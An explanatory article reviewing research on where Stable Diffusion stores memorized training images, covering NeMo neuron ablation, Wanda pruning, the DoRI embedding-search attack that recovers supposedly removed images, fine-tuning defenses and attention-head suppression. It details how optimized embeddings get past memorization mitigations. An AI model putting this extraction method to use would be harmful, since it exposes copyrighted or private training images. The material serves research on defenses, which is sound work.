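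$$\ell = \left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\right\|^2$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *y* for the caption's embedding, the list of vectors that a separate text encoder produces. The caption guides the process through cross-attention, in which each region of the image takes information from the words most relevant to it. If *z* is the image's current internal state, the layer computes queries $Q = zW_Q$ from the image, and keys $K = yW_K$ and values $V = yW_V$ from the caption. Its output is

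$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is a scaling constant. The queries and keys determine which words each region attends to, and the values determine what it receives from them.

Researchers use SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. It turns the generated image and the training image into vectors and measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. A score above 0.7 usually counts as a reproduction. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 500 captions from its training data that are known to trigger memorized content. For 112 of these captions, the model reproduces the training image almost exactly (verbatim memorization). For the other 388, it repeats only part of the image, such as the layout or an object (template memorization).

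### Neurons for each caption

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) first made the case for locality. Its method, NeMo, searches the value layers of cross-attention for the neurons responsible for each memorized caption. A memorized caption leads to nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise, so NeMo tests for memorization by running only the first denoising step from ten different starting points and measuring how similar the model's changes to the noise are. A caption counts as memorized if the similarity between any two runs exceeds 0.428, a threshold based on 50,000 ordinary captions.

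NeMo then looks for neurons with unusual activations. For each neuron, it computes

$$\text{z-score} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *a* is the neuron's average absolute activation on the memorized caption, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation on ordinary captions. For example, a neuron that averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a z-score of 6 if its activation rises to 1.0. NeMo switches off all neurons with z-scores beyond 5 in either direction. If the caption still counts as memorized, it lowers the cutoff by 0.25 and adds the most active neurons in each layer, and repeats this until the similarity falls below the threshold. Finally, it switches the neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time, and keeps only those whose return would make the caption count as memorized again.

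The median number of neurons left was four for verbatim memorization and 21 for template memorization. A single neuron was enough for 28 captions, and two-thirds of the verbatim captions needed five or fewer. Switching these neurons off reduced the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09 for verbatim captions, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. Image quality barely changed even with 750 of the neurons off. As a check, Hintersdorf and colleagues ran NeMo on 500 ordinary captions and found no neurons for 442 of them.

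These counts are the number of neurons that must be turned off to disrupt the image, not the number that help produce it. Before the last stage, the medians were 26.5 and 674.5. Some neurons also contributed to several images. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions.

Hintersdorf and colleagues describe single neurons as memorizing images, but they also offer a more careful interpretation, that the neurons trigger the reproduction and other parts of the network, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out. The formula for the values supports this interpretation. A neuron in a value layer computes one number for each token of the caption, and the image has no effect on that number. The neuron could therefore signal that a particular caption is present, but it could hardly contain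 the details of a picture.

### Weights that memorized captions share

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, searched the feed-forward layers instead and looked for weights common to many captions. They used Wanda, a method developed for shrinking language models, which scores the weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|h_j\|$$

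where $\|h_j\|$ is the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies, taken across a set of captions. A weight of −0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 with an input of size 0.5 scores only 1. They selected a weight if it was in the top 1% of its row and scored higher on memorized captions than on an empty one, then set the selected weights to zero.

They did this separately for ten sets of ten captions in Stable Diffusion v1.5. The weights selected for the different sets overlapped strongly, especially in some of the early and late layers. Each pruned model also reproduced less of the images for the 490 captions not used to choose its weights. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on a small image collection with 100 pictures duplicated 50 times each. An extraction attack recovered eight of the duplicated pictures before pruning and none afterward.

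The results on the 490 other captions are good evidence that memorized captions depend on some of the same weights. The overlap is weaker evidence. Each weight's score depends partly on its size, which is the same for every set of captions, so some overlap is inevitable. Comparing memorized captions with an empty caption also doesn't show whether the method would have selected many of the same weights for ten ordinary captions.

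Weights identified using ten captions can matter for hundreds of unrelated images, so they probably perform some common step in reproducing those images. This also fits poorly with the idea that the weights contain the pictures. The benchmarks on text raised a similar problem, because many memorized passages seem to share the same neurons.

### Bringing the images back

Both methods were tested with captions as inputs. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other inputs could still produce the images. All five NeMo researchers co-wrote this paper, which rejects the assumption behind their earlier method.

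Their test, DoRI, uses the training loss given above but leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the caption's embedding:

$$y^{(i+1)} = y^{(i)} - \eta\,\nabla_y\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y^{(i)})\right\|^2$$

The step size is η, and $x_t$ is a noisy version of the memorized image. Each step changes the embedding so that the model becomes better at recovering that image. The result need not correspond to any words a person could type. The researchers allowed 50 steps and then generated ten images from each embedding. An image counted as reproduced if any of the ten scored above 0.7. These are the results for verbatim memorization:

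| Model and images | Original caption | Altered embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized images after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized images after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Non-memorized images, unpruned model | 0% | 0% to 2% |

The range in the last row reflects two different figures in the paper. The row is essential because DoRI uses the target image in its search, so the embedding itself could end up describing the picture. An embedding has 59,136 numbers, while the compressed version of an image that the model works with has only 16,384. With 1,000 steps, Kowalczuk and colleagues could make the model reproduce each of 100 photographs it had not memorized, so recovering an image this way doesn't prove that the weights contain it.

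After NeMo, the search recovered 73% of the memorized images in a single step. Non-memorized images typically needed about 500 steps, and images the model had generated from ordinary captions needed about 200. This difference in speed is convincing evidence that NeMo left most of the information in place, although a model that had never trained on the images would be an even better comparison.

Wanda was harder to overcome. One step recovered 2% of the images and 25 steps recovered 49%. Wanda may have damaged more of what the model needs to produce the images, perhaps because it prunes layers that process the image itself. When the researchers pruned 10% of the weights instead of 1%, DoRI recovered only 1% of the images, but image quality fell sharply. FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, rose from 16.86 to 37.34. DoRI still recovered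 99% of the images after five rounds of repeating NeMo on each new set of altered embeddings.

A smaller test on Stable Diffusion v2.0 gave similar results. The researchers found 32 clearly memorized images. DoRI recovered all of them after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

### Is the memory spread out?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization in these models is not local. Their recovery results support this conclusion better than their other tests do.

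They first ran DoRI on one memorized image from 100 random starting embeddings. All 100 searches succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were even farther apart than the starting points. Starting from the embeddings of 100 ordinary captions gave the same result. Triggers for an image therefore exist throughout the embedding space, but they could still have something in common. If every search added the same vector to its starting point, the distances between the embeddings would not change, and a single neuron could respond to that vector. The distances grew, so the searches must have done more than add a shared vector, but the growth doesn't rule out that they also added one.

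The researchers compared the activations that these 100 triggers produced during the first denoising step. The activations differed from one another about as much as those for the captions of 100 different memorized images. In the value layers that NeMo searches, this adds little to the first result, because those activations are the embedding multiplied by a fixed matrix. Widely scattered embeddings will therefore usually produce widely scattered activations. In the feed-forward layers, the activations for the single image varied slightly less, but still a lot.

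The researchers then compared activations in the rest of the network. In layers that work directly on the image, activations differed more between different images than between triggers for the same image, and this gap widened in deeper layers. They consider this unsurprising, since different images should produce different activations. We would also see this pattern if many routes led to the same stored image.

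A third test measured whether NeMo and Wanda select the same weights when given different triggers for one image. For two triggers that lead to the selections *A* and *B*, the agreement is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Wanda's agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. These high figures are misleading because the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement, and NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers.

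Two selections of equal size with an agreement of 0.6 share 75% of their weights, whereas two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005. This overlap is therefore far above chance, although Kowalczuk and colleagues describe it as limited. The stronger evidence against locality is that the weights selected using different triggers for one image agreed no more than those selected using captions for different images. The methods repeatedly find some of the same weights, but those weights are not specific to the image.

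The two methods also gave different results about which layers matter. NeMo found neurons in only four layers, while Wanda found weights in all of them. This difference is weak evidence against either method, because NeMo searches value layers and Wanda searches feed-forward layers, so they could not have selected the same weights even if both were right.

### Retraining the whole model

As a remedy, Kowalczuk and colleagues propose fine-tuning all the model's weights. They repeatedly use DoRI to find embeddings that trigger a memorized image, then train the model to generate similar images, not copies, from those embeddings. They also train it on ordinary images and captions to preserve its quality. For the 112 images memorized verbatim, this takes about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

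After five passes, DoRI recovered only 2% of the images, and FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Other measures of image quality showed some loss, but further training on ordinary images reversed most of it. SISS, an earlier method for removing individual images by fine-tuning, left 39% of the images recoverable.

The remedy is weaker against a longer search. When DoRI started from random embeddings and ran for 100 steps, it recovered 29% of the memorized images. It also recovered 8% of non-memorized images, although those searches started from the images' own captions. When the fine-tuning also used 100-step searches, recovery of memorized images fell to 5%. The result therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the developer searches for triggers. As before, calling an image "removed" means that a particular search failed to recover it.

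The remedy's success also doesn't show that the images were spread across the model, because fine-tuning every weight changes the ones that hold an image, even if there are only a few.

### A few attention heads

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, made a new case for locality. They compared each cross-attention head's behavior with the caption and with an empty caption, which image generators normally process side by side to strengthen the caption's influence. If $A^c$ and $A^u$ are the head's two attention maps, its score is

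$$S = 1-\cos(A^c,A^u)$$

A high score means the caption strongly changes where the head attends. With memorized captions, a few heads in the first four layers scored much higher than the rest, while scores were more even with ordinary captions.

The method selects the three highest-scoring heads in each of those layers for Stable Diffusion v1.4, or four for v2.0, at the first denoising step. It doesn't switch them off completely. If $H^c$ and $H^u$ are a head's outputs with the caption and without it, the method calculates the difference $R = H^c-H^u$ and removes the part of $H^c$ that lies in that direction:

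$$\tilde H^c = H^c - \lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c,R\rangle}{\|R\|^2}\,R$$

With the default λ = 1, if the output is (3, 1) with the caption and (1, 1) without it, the result is (0, 1). The component that the caption changed becomes 0, and the other stays the same.

Across the 500 captions for v1.4, this reduced the average similarity to the training image from 0.512 to 0.158. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell from 0.301 to 0.259. On v2.0, similarity fell from 0.631 to 0.266. Images for ordinary captions hardly changed. Completely switching off the selected heads suppressed the copies equally well but reduced the match with the caption more.

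Lian and colleagues also tried intervening in different layers of v1.4. Intervening in any later group of four layers reduced similarity only to between 0.396 and 0.441. Intervening in all 12 later layers reduced it to 0.218 but also lowered the CLIP score to 0.193. The early layers are therefore the most efficient place to interrupt a memorized caption, though not the only one. In a separate ablation of the early layers, suppressing the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect, while suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect.

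The selected heads contained 61.40% of the neurons that NeMo had identified, and 77.14% of those in the first four layers. Each cross-attention layer in v1.4 has eight heads, so three chosen at random from each layer would contain 37.5% of the neurons on average, which means the two methods agree well beyond chance.

But this agreement doesn't resolve the objection from DoRI, because Lian and colleagues tested their method on the original captions and did not search for altered embeddings. Both their method and NeMo could have correctly identified how those captions trigger the images and still have missed other ways to trigger them. The new method might do better than NeMo because it selects heads separately for each input, so it could select different ones for an altered embedding. Running DoRI with the selected heads suppressed would test this. Even if the method blocked altered embeddings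 too, anyone with a copy of the model could turn it off, because it changes no weights.

### The route and the stored image

The dispute depends on the difference between the route from a particular prompt to an image and the place where the model stores that image. Suppose the later layers produce a training image whenever the signal from the earlier layers exceeds 5. The original caption sends a signal of 8, of which 6 passes through neuron A. Switching off A reduces the signal to 2, so the model draws something else. An altered embedding might then send a signal of 7 through neurons B and C and bring the image back. The caption needed neuron A to produce the image, but the information about the image was in the later layers throughout.

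On this reading, most of the experimental results are compatible. NeMo and the head-suppression method find bottlenecks on the route from the caption to the image. Lian and colleagues suggest that the early layers act as "semantic routing bottlenecks", where the caption first determines the subject and layout. DoRI shows that blocking such a bottleneck leaves other routes open. It refutes only the stronger claim that the neurons NeMo finds contain the image.

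A small part of the model may still contain the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that memorization could be local in components they did not examine closely, such as self-attention or the convolutional layers. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that switching off convolutional neurons did not prevent copying, but their search was also limited. To show that a set of weights stores an image, researchers would need to remove those weights and find that triggers from all over the embedding space no longer reproduce the image, while the model can still draw similar pictures.

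### What carries over to text

None of the four studies tested a language model, and Hintersdorf and colleagues mention text only as a possible next step. The distinction between route and storage still applies to language models. If a model stops reciting a passage after an ablation, the removed part may only have connected the prefix used in the test to the passage. Shifted or reworded prompts can recover supposedly removed text, which fits this explanation.

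Recognizing the prompt and producing the memorized content are harder to separate in a language model. In Stable Diffusion, the caption enters through dedicated layers, so it is clear where it starts to influence the image. A language model processes the prompt and the passage with the same layers, and each token it generates becomes part of the prompt for the next. A component that recognizes the opening words may therefore also help produce later ones.

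The practical risk also depends on what an attacker has access to. DoRI requires the model's weights. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used an existing method that searches for actual words, it recovered none of the images after pruning. Pruning might therefore be useful to a company that lets users enter only text, but a company that releases its weights could not rely on it.

Researchers could run a similar test on an edited language model by adjusting the prefix's embeddings until the missing passage returned. As with images, they would have to limit the number of steps, because a long enough search might produce a passage the model had never seen. The limit would have to be low enough that the search could not produce comparable texts from outside the training data.
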